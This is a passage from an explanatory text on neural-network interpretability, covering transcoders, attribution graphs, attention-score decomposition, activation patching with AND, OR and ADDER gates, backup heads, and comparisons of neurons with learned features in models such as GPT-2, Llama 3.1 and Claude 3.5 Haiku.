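A mode is a group of neurons that often contribute together, but the network may not need all of them at once. For example, two neurons that can replace each other would appear in the same mode if the same images activate both. The modes in the study use only positive contributions, so they leave out inhibition.

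Melander and colleagues also studied three-layer networks that model the retina. The networks predict the responses of 4 to 17 ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. Earlier research had found that the hidden units closely match recordings from other retinal cells, although the networks were not trained on those recordings. Melander and colleagues set out to explain a number that measures how unusual the ganglion cells' combined response is.

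Different modes drove the cells at different times. A single active mode often made different cells sensitive to similar patterns of light. When several modes were active, a cell's sensitivity depended on the combination, and ranged from a simple spot with a contrasting surround to oriented or textured patterns. The patterns a ganglion cell responds to at a given moment therefore depend on which groups of hidden units are active together. So far this has been shown only in models, but their units resemble real cells, so experimenters could test it in a retina.

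### From feature to feature in a language model

In language models, transcoders make it possible to read contributions from one interpretable unit to another. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the split from the structure of the residual stream. Let e be the encoder vector of a later feature, b its bias, and x the residual stream that it reads. Its pre-activation is

z = e·x + b

The stream x is a sum of earlier outputs, and a transcoder approximates each feed-forward output as a constant plus a sum of decoder vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activation aᵢ. Substituting this into the equation gives

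z ≈ Σ aᵢ(dᵢ·e) + e·(embedding) + e·(attention outputs) + constant

The term aᵢ(dᵢ·e) is the contribution of earlier feature i, its activation times a fixed weight.

The attention term needs one more step. An attention head multiplies the stream at an earlier token by a fixed matrix, W, and by the amount of attention that the head pays to that token. If the amount of attention is α and the stream at the earlier token is x′, the contribution is

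α × (Wᵀe)·x′

Splitting x′ into features in the same way gives a contribution for each feature at the earlier token. Repeating this for the strongest contributors traces a feature back through the layers to the words of the text.

The fixed weights also show, without any input text, which tokens would directly raise a feature's pre-activation. This is done by multiplying the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

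Researchers tested the method by trying to identify features without looking at the texts that activated them. In one case, a feature in layer 8 fired strongly on the 37th token of a text they had not seen. They traced its contributions to features for a semicolon at that token, a year just before it, a surname before the year and an opening bracket a few tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations. When they then read the text, it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and other examples that strongly activated the feature also came from citations.

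This is good evidence that the contributions were meaningful, because the researchers could not have chosen an explanation to fit the text. It does not show whether the feature needs all four elements, which also depends on how far the pre-activation exceeded zero.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The most relevant features in layer 10 responded to years in a particular range and raised the scores of the years that follow. These features' strongest fixed connections through one attention head came from features for two-digit numbers. There are only 100 such numbers among more than 50,000 tokens, so this is unlikely to be chance.

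Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders are approximations and may lose important information. They also present only a few case studies, and their method treats the attention patterns as fixed.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach to whole prompts using cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature at each token, each token embedding and each likely output. It also has error nodes for the parts of the feed-forward outputs that the features don't reproduce.

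With the attention patterns and the normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. A path can run straight along the residual stream or pass through one or more attention heads. Each head on the path multiplies the signal by its attention on this prompt and by its fixed matrix. For token embeddings and error nodes, which have no activation of their own, aₛ is 1.

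Since the target's input is the sum of everything that earlier nodes added to the stream, the incoming edges add up to its pre-activation:

zₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

Suppose a target receives input from three features and an error node.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Feature 3 | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |
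| Pre-activation | | | 2.9 |

The features use JumpReLU, so the target fires only if this total exceeds its cut-off. With a cut-off of 2.6, the target fires, but removing any one of the error node, feature 1 or feature 2 would stop it from firing if everything else stayed the same. With a cut-off of 1.0, it would fire without feature 2 but not without feature 1. The edges are the same in both cases, so one also needs the cut-off to work out which sources are necessary for the target to fire.

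Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important ones. They ignore the signs of the edges, rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and calculate each node's total influence on the output along all paths. They then drop nodes with little influence, followed by weak edges. This typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes. The remaining edges no longer add up to the pre-activation, so one can't use a pruned graph to check whether a feature would still fire without a certain input.

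In one example, an 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph for this prompt, features for "plays" and "sport" lead to features that raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan lead to features related to basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football".

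Error nodes can make a graph unreadable. They have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in garbled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace the inputs to the features related to refusal.

### Large weights that never matter

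A graph describes a single prompt. To describe the model in general, one can look at the weights between features, leaving out paths through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues call these virtual weights. The virtual weight V(s,t) from a source feature s to a target feature t is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

Many of the largest virtual weights are meaningless. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. If two features are never active together, the weight between them can be large without affecting anything the model does. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest connections were to features with no clear link to games.

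The correction is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

corrected weight = V(s,t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is the average over a large collection of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on texts where the target is strongly active. The fraction is zero if the source and target are never active together. After this correction, many more of the strongest connections to the game feature made sense.

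The four-input neuron shows a drawback of the correction. If all sixteen combinations of its inputs are equally common, the corrected weights are as follows.

| Input | Weight | Average when the neuron fires, weighted by activation | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Input 4 always stops the neuron from firing, so the two are never active together and the input's corrected weight is zero. The correction gives the same result for an inhibitory input that always works as for a connection that never matters. A weaker inhibitory input that sometimes failed to stop the neuron would keep part of its weight. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that their method handles inhibition badly for this reason.

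They also found that some extremely small weights became large after the correction because the two features were so often active together. A high corrected weight may therefore reflect the texts more than the model. An alternative is to study only the features that are active on a narrow task. When they did this for addition, most of the uncorrected connections were interpretable, but few tasks have such clear boundaries.

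### Features that are absent from the graph

Attribution graphs have a related problem with inhibition, because they include only active features. An inhibitory feature that is off has an activation of zero, so its edge is also zero, just as input 4 contributes nothing when off. A feature that other features have suppressed does not appear in the graph, even if its inactivity explains the output.

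Ameisen and colleagues found an important example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people or questions with known answers suppress them. When the model makes up an answer, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph for that answer omits them.

Adding an inactive feature to the graph and calculating its incoming edges shows what kept it below its cut-off, but there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing similar prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examining the features that were active in at least one of the two. This is the same idea as choosing a reference that differs from the actual case in one respect, and it works well when one already suspects which difference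 matters. The researchers suggest that a more general search might look for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed.

### Why information moved

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that features for "Sally" at the earlier token contributed to this output, but not the interesting part, which is that the heads attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph mostly shows that the letter B came from the option labelled B.

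Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting the attention score itself. A head calculates a score for each pair of positions from the residual stream at the position that receives the information (the query side) and at the position that might supply it (the key side). If x is the stream on the query side, y the stream on the key side, and M a fixed matrix for the head, the score is

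xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ(vᵢᵀMvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

The v's are the feature vectors, aᵢ is the activation of feature i on the query side, and cⱼ is the activation of feature j on the key side. Each pair of features contributes one term, and the terms sum to the score. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the fixed weight is 0.5, the pair contributes 3. If either feature is absent, the pair contributes nothing. These terms are joint effects like those in a bilinear layer, so the contributions directly show which features must be present together.

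In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. With "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" on the query side matched a feature for "the token after Mary" on the key side, and, separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt, were weak.

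Kamath and colleagues also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads, which leads to the answer "Yes", had higher scores when "yellow" was on the query side and "banana" was on the key side. Another group, which leads to "No", had higher scores for "red" and "banana". The same heads also distinguished between correct and incorrect sums. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

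Connecting the scores to a graph also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. With transcoders, an edge can cross many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. A head's contribution to an edge is then the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention between their positions, and a fixed weight. Unlike with transcoders, however, contributions through the feed-forward layers are not linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

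The split also explains only a position's score, not the attention it receives, which depends on the scores at other positions too. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first gets only 50%, although its own score is unchanged. One can examine the scores at the other positions, but there is no automatic way yet to find the ones that matter. For the multiple-choice question, the method showed that heads attended to the correct option because of "correct answer" features there. Error nodes hid most of the information about how the model had determined that the answer was correct.

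### How far back the inputs are

People often interpret a neuron by looking at the tokens on which it fires and the few words before them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested whether this is enough to interpret neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer language model. They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer and found the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly, for both positive and negative activations. They then divided each activation among the preceding tokens using gradient times input, freezing the nonlinearities and applying the half rule to gated neurons.

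The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation came from tokens further back. For example, a neuron may fire on the word "it" because of a name two sentences earlier, which someone looking only at the nearby words would miss.

The passages were at most 128 tokens long, so the study could not detect inputs from further away, and nearby tokens may explain even less in longer texts. It also covered only each neuron's strongest activations, and weaker ones may depend on different inputs. Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns, so tokens got no credit for affecting where the heads attended. In the Aunt Sally example, their method would credit "Sally" for the information that a head copied from it, but not the second "Aunt" for directing the head there.

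## Changing inputs and internal units to test a decomposition

An attribution graph describes a single, unmodified run of a model. But saying that a feature fired because of three earlier features implies that it would have behaved differently without them. For a neuron's direct inputs, this difference can be calculated from the weights. For earlier features, the calculation depends on frozen attention, on features that only approximate the model, or on correlations in recorded data. The decomposition therefore remains a hypothesis until someone changes an input or an internal unit and compares the result with the prediction.

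### Single and paired changes

Suppose we didn't know the weights of the four-input neuron and could only switch its inputs on or off and see whether it fires. We could start from a case where it fires and switch inputs off, or from a case where it doesn't and switch inputs on.

| Starting case | Change | Pre-activation | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 on | none | 1.7 | yes |
| | remove 1 | −0.3 | no |
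| | remove 2 | 0.2 | yes |
| | remove 3 | 0.7 | yes |
| | add 4 | −0.3 | no |
| | remove 2 and 3 | −0.8 | no |
| all off | none | −2.8 | no |
| | add 1 | −0.8 | no |
| | add 2 | −1.3 | no |
| | add 3 | −1.8 | no |
| | add 1 and 2 | 0.7 | yes |
| | add 1 and 3 | 0.2 | yes |
| | add 2 and 3 | −0.3 | no |

Changing one input at a time in the first case correctly shows that input 1 must be on and input 4 must be off, but it makes inputs 2 and 3 look irrelevant. In the second case, it makes every input look irrelevant. In both cases, we have to change two inputs at once to discover that the neuron needs input 2 or input 3 to be on.

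The case with only input 1 on appears twice in the table, as a double removal and as a single addition. With three excitatory inputs, the two starting cases and the single changes from them cover all eight combinations of those inputs, so we could work out the rule by combining the two sets of results. With ten inputs, they would cover only 22 of 1,024 combinations.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The usual experiment on a language model uses two prompts. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Alice", the prompt no longer favors "Mary". Researchers run both prompts and copy one component's activation from one run into the other. Corrupting, or noising, copies an activation from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt. Restoring, or denoising, does the reverse. According to *Many Circuits,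 One Mechanism* (2026), a component is necessary if corrupting it harms performance, and sufficient if restoring it brings performance back.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests find different things. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, developed this observation into a method for classifying the connections in a model. They distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs: an AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums their separate effects. They built each gate from ReLUs in a tiny transformer with two attention heads, A₁ and A₂. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER, where A₂ outputs 1.5. The sum of the two outputs is x.

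| Gate | Both heads | Only A₁ | Only A₂ | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The corrupting test starts with both heads working. Corrupting either one turns the AND gate off but leaves the OR gate on, so the test finds both members of the AND gate and neither member of the OR gate. The restoring test starts with neither head working. Restoring either one turns the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate off, so this test finds only the OR gate's members. The ADDER's output changes in every case, so both tests find both of its members.

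Most methods for finding the connections behind a behaviour test connections only by corrupting them, and they handle OR gates badly. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and leaves out each one whose removal makes little difference. It discards whichever member of an OR gate it tests first and keeps the other, so the result depends on the order of the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) reported this failure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients leave all the other connections in place, so they miss both members. A third approach learns a mask that keeps as few connections as possible while preserving the output. The mask keeps one member, and its random starting values determine which.

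Chen and colleagues run both tests and compare the lists of connections each one finds. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. The lists should be about equally long. If the list from corrupting is much longer, it will contain ADDER connections that the shorter list leaves out, and the method will mislabel them as AND.

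This scheme assumes that each component is a single kind of gate, but one neuron can combine several kinds. If we record only whether the four-input neuron fires, we find input 1 by corrupting and nothing by restoring. The scheme then labels input 1 as AND and misses inputs 2 and 3. If we record the ReLU activation instead, we find all three excitatory inputs by corrupting, because removing any of them lowers the activation, and still nothing by restoring. The scheme then labels the neuron as an AND of all three inputs, although it still fires when either input 2 or input 3 alone is removed.

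Chen and colleagues tested their labels in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They removed one or two connections to the same component, 30 times for each component, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The results for single removals partly follow from how the labels were assigned, which was by making single changes. The results for pairs are better evidence because the labeling method had not used pairs.

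They also compared the connections found by the combined method with those found by corrupting alone, using lists of 100 to 5,000 connections. The tests covered the Mary and John task, completing a range of years, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined method's connections damaged the model more, as expected if its lists included more of the backup routes. Its lists also varied less between 30 runs with different random seeds. For lists of 5,000 connections on the Mary and John task, pairs from corrupting alone differed in 127 more connections than pairs from the combined method when both methods used greedy search, and in about 510 more when both used learned masks.

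When the model ran on only the listed connections, the combined method did about as well as corrupting alone. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. A list with only one member of each OR gate can reproduce the behaviour well, and the missing member matters only when something else fails.

AND gates typically joined components with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input from both heads that detect repeated words and heads that track the previous word. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function. The number of gates of each kind is less informative because it depended heavily on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three kinds of connection, while learned masks found far more ADDER connections.

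### Backups and interactions

The Mary and John task also has a well-known example of redundancy. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output, and eight others can serve as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

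They prove that measurements of single units in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the known components first, then retest each remaining one and rank it by how much its effect has grown. In the four-input neuron, removing input 3 stops the firing only once input 2 is gone. The method requires only a few runs per candidate, far fewer than testing every combination.

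A known backup ranked above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead, with similar damage to the model, lowered the figure to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method finds backups only for components that researchers already know about.

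Subtracting the effect of restoring a component from the effect of corrupting it gives what *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls an interaction effect. This difference equals the Harsanyi dividend of two inputs, the component and the rest of the model. For either head in the toy gates above, it is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

Restoring one of the three main heads raised the preference for the correct name by 2.58, but corrupting it lowered the preference by only 0.29. Restoring heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect, while corrupting them had a clear effect. The choice of test can therefore change which components seem important. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.996, on a task where the two prompts differed by one word, to 0.10 for the largest GPT-2 model on the task with years.

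However, a component's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which specific components it interacts with. Four backup heads had negative interactions, as substitutes for the main heads would, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were corrupted. Another backup head's interaction was close to zero, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found these relationships only by changing components together.

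Even a paired test can mislead if it measures the wrong output. Like the Shapley interaction index, it makes inputs 2 and 3 look like an OR gate in the step unit and an AND gate in the ReLU neuron, although the two neurons fire in the same cases.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to test an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". On one of the graph's parallel paths, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 together activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths carry the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for a sum near 92. The paths combine in features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. The parallelogram constraint prevents a single feature from detecting a general sum in one step, so an intermediate feature such as "_6 + _9" is necessary.

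To test the graph, the researchers took one group of similar features at a time, set each feature to the negative of its original activation, and recorded what happened to later features and the answer.

| Features suppressed | Effect |
|---|---|
| first number ends in 6 | final-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | final-digit path suppressed, size path mostly intact, answer 91 |
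| rough size of either number | size path suppressed, final-digit path intact |
| "_6 + _9" | answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| sum ends in 95 | answers spread over a wider range |

These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate. The answer of 98 is especially striking because it has the original tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give the final digit of 6 + 6, and so 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

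The suppressions are weaker evidence that the "_6 + _9" feature needs both of its inputs, because reversing an input is a larger change than removing it. If a feature contributes c to a later pre-activation, removing it lowers the total by c and reversing it lowers the total by 2c. In the four-input neuron, removing input 3 leaves a pre-activation of 0.7, but reversing it leaves −0.3, which would make input 3 look necessary when it isn't. Ameisen and colleagues reversed features because setting them to zero often changed the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

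Changing the prompt gives better evidence that a feature requires a combination of inputs. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. These plots completely describe each feature's behaviour on this task. The researchers had mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5 when they used only examples from ordinary text.

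This picture agrees with an earlier study of individual neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each slightly raise the scores of plausible answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. For each arithmetic operation, the researchers selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, and they matched 91% of the selected neurons to a recognisable rule.

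They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Many answers stayed correct because several other rules still supported them. In a second test, they switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem. In Pythia-6.9B, another language model, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, far more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. As with inputs 2 and 3, the model often still worked without one source of support, but not without all of them.

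Problems that Llama 3 got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of applicable rules. But on the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues add to this by showing how the rules connect, with simple features of the operands combining into more precise features of the sum.

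### Checking attribution graphs in general

Examples like this one might be unusually clear, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs for 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn, measured how much the activations of later features changed, and compared this with the influence the graph predicted along all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. The comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly distinguished excitation from inhibition.

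Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because with attention frozen, a direct edge is a fixed linear effect, and changing the source almost has to change the target as predicted. In the addition example, suppressing the final-digit features was therefore nearly certain to reduce the "_6 + _9" feature they feed directly. The effects on later features and on the answer are a stronger test, because the substitute network could be wrong about how the original model responds at those points.

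A broader check made the same change in the original model and the substitute network, then compared the effects on their internal activations. In an 18-layer model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of exactly 0.4, so these figures fit a substitute that got the size of the effect right but its direction somewhat wrong.

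The agreement became much worse over later layers, and errors in size grew faster than errors in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the substitute doesn't. Larger sets of features did not solve the problem, and made the errors in size worse. So a graph is more reliable for effects a layer or two after a change than for a long chain of effects.

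Other methods have passed similar tests. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares predicted interactions with the effect of cutting a component's connections to later layers in Pythia-6.9B. Within layers, the rank correlation was 0.86 for connections to attention heads and 0.90 for connections to feed-forward layers. The effect was measured on the model's overall prediction quality, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.72 for pairs of features. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to an image generator. It tests them by removing features in the original generator, because a test in the substitute would automatically agree with the graph. It reports accuracy comparable to the language-model result.

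A substitute can also reproduce the original model's output through different steps. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to two sorting programs that return the same list but sort it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a small network with a known logical task, that cross-layer transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Removing an early input could have the effect predicted by a graph of these shortcuts, even though the graph omits the intermediate steps. Detecting the error would require changing the intermediate units of the original model.

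### Frozen attention and grouped changes

Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed during their interventions. This matches the assumptions of the graph, but leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the heads attend. In normal operation, suppressing a feature might make a head attend to a different token, which could increase the damage or bring in a substitute for the lost information. Kamath and colleagues' method of splitting attention scores between pairs of features can help predict these changes, but testing the predictions requires letting the attention patterns change.

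The researchers also had to choose a range of layers for the interventions. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so they changed its output up to a certain layer and held the feed-forward outputs in that range fixed. This kept effects from spreading through the feed-forward layers within the range. The researchers usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, so the results are good evidence that an effect exists but a poor estimate of its normal size.

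Most of the case studies changed whole groups of related features at once, and the researchers chose these groups by hand. This is a sensible way to handle redundancy, since removing one of several similar features may do very little. But a grouped change cannot show how the features in the group work together. For example, removing inputs 2 and 3 together silences the four-input neuron, where either input can replace the other, and it would also silence a neuron with a bias of −4.0, where all three excitatory inputs are required. One has to remove inputs 2 and 3 separately to tell these cases apart.

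## Comparing decomposition methods on shared tests

An intervention can show that a decomposition made a wrong prediction. To find out whether another method would have done better, researchers apply several methods to the same model and task. In most of these tests, they use each method to rank the model's internal units by their contribution to some behaviour. They then keep only the top-ranked units, together called a circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

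### Faithfulness and completeness

Let m measure the behaviour, for example by how much the model's score for the correct verb exceeds its score for the incorrect one. Masking a unit here usually means replacing its activation with its average over a set of sentences. Two scores are common:

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit masked − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit masked − m₀) / (m of the intact model − m₀)

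where m₀ is the value with every unit masked. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because nothing is left without it. If the intact model prefers the correct verb by 4.0, the circuit alone by 3.6, the model without the circuit by 0.4, and the fully masked model by 0, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. This completeness is unrelated to the axiom of the same name, which requires contributions to add up.

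Masking a neuron by replacing its activation with its average hardly affects it if it is equally active in all the test sentences. A small circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" therefore contains what distinguishes the two cases, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare neurons with learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are". They paired each sentence with one whose subject or verb differed in grammatical number. For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others.

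Arora and colleagues first ranked the units with Integrated Gradients. They used the neurons' activations as units, whereas earlier comparisons had used the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, which mix together the activations of all the layer's neurons. With activations, they needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size. They suggest that this is because each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which makes the network more likely to store something meaningful in individual neurons. Single entries of the layer's output, like those of the residual stream, need not mean anything.

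Features from sparse autoencoders still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. This gap closed when the researchers switched to relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the difference between a unit's activations on the two partner sentences by a gradient. RelP computes the gradient with the attention patterns, the normalisation and the σ(z) part of SiLU frozen, and with the half rule for gated neurons. With about 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, both scores were nearly perfect. RelP needs one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needed ten in this test.

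RelP helped the autoencoder features only slightly or not at all, which is why the neurons caught up with them. Its advantage over Integrated Gradients is less certain, because the test used ten steps and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends 20 to 300. The tested version also varies internal activations instead of the network's inputs, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy the original axioms.

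The main findings held up when the researchers used a reference of zero instead of a partner sentence, and when they masked units with zeros instead of averages. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, activations again gave much smaller circuits than layer outputs and did about as well as features. Quadrupling the number of features in the smaller model made little difference.

Connections between neurons were harder to reduce to a short list. Starting from the 1,000 top-ranked neurons, RelP reached a faithfulness above 0.8 with about 100,000 connections. It worked best when the researchers blocked paths through other neurons, so that each connection represented only a direct effect.

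Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public set of tasks for comparing such methods. The units in this benchmark are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. The score is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | Average over five tasks, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
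| Activation difference times ordinary gradient | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, varying the model's inputs | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients, varying internal activations | 0.16 |
| Random ranking | 0.74 |

RelP was best or joint best on three tasks, but its average was no better than the ordinary gradient's. The main evidence for freezing the nonlinearities therefore comes from the results for single neurons.

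### Neurons against learned features

Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They compared the features of cross-layer transcoders with those of ordinary transcoders, which write to only one layer, and with raw neurons. They limited the number of active neurons by setting neuron activations below a threshold to zero. Cross-layer features did best and neurons clearly did worst on two automated measures of interpretability and on how closely each reproduced the model for a given number of active units.

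Features also gave better attribution graphs. One measure was the average number of steps from the input tokens to the output, since shorter paths are easier to follow. Another was the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. The third, completeness, gives partial credit for the share of important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes, and its best score is 1. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for ordinary transcoders.

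The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest.

| | Arora and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 | an 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Text | four sentence patterns | varied prompts |
| How they chose neurons | by contribution to the output | by size of activation |
| Learned features | sparse autoencoders | transcoders |
| What they measured | control over one behaviour | interpretability, reconstruction and traceable influence |

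Choosing neurons by activation puts them at a disadvantage, because activation is a poor guide to a neuron's effect on the output, and the threshold removes weak activations that can matter together. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier study never ran its own tracing method with neurons in place of features. But they did not test cross-layer transcoders, the features that had done best, and their scores do not measure whether anyone can understand the 200 neurons. It could easily be true both that a few hundred neurons control verb agreement and that features make graphs of ordinary text easier to read. Settling the question would require choosing neurons and cross-layer features by the same rule, in the same model, and scoring both sets on control and readability.

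Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so a graph of all of them needs no error nodes, although it would be far too large to read. In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues allowed the circuit to include the autoencoders' error terms as ordinary units. This favoured the features, because an error term can carry a lot of information that no feature explains, but the neurons still matched the features.

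Using neurons also requires no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders take significant compute to train, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but think that clearer circuits justify it when many people use the same set. They add that researchers can still learn something useful by applying the rest of the method to neurons. The extra compute is harder to justify for someone studying how a model changes during training, who might need new features for every saved version.

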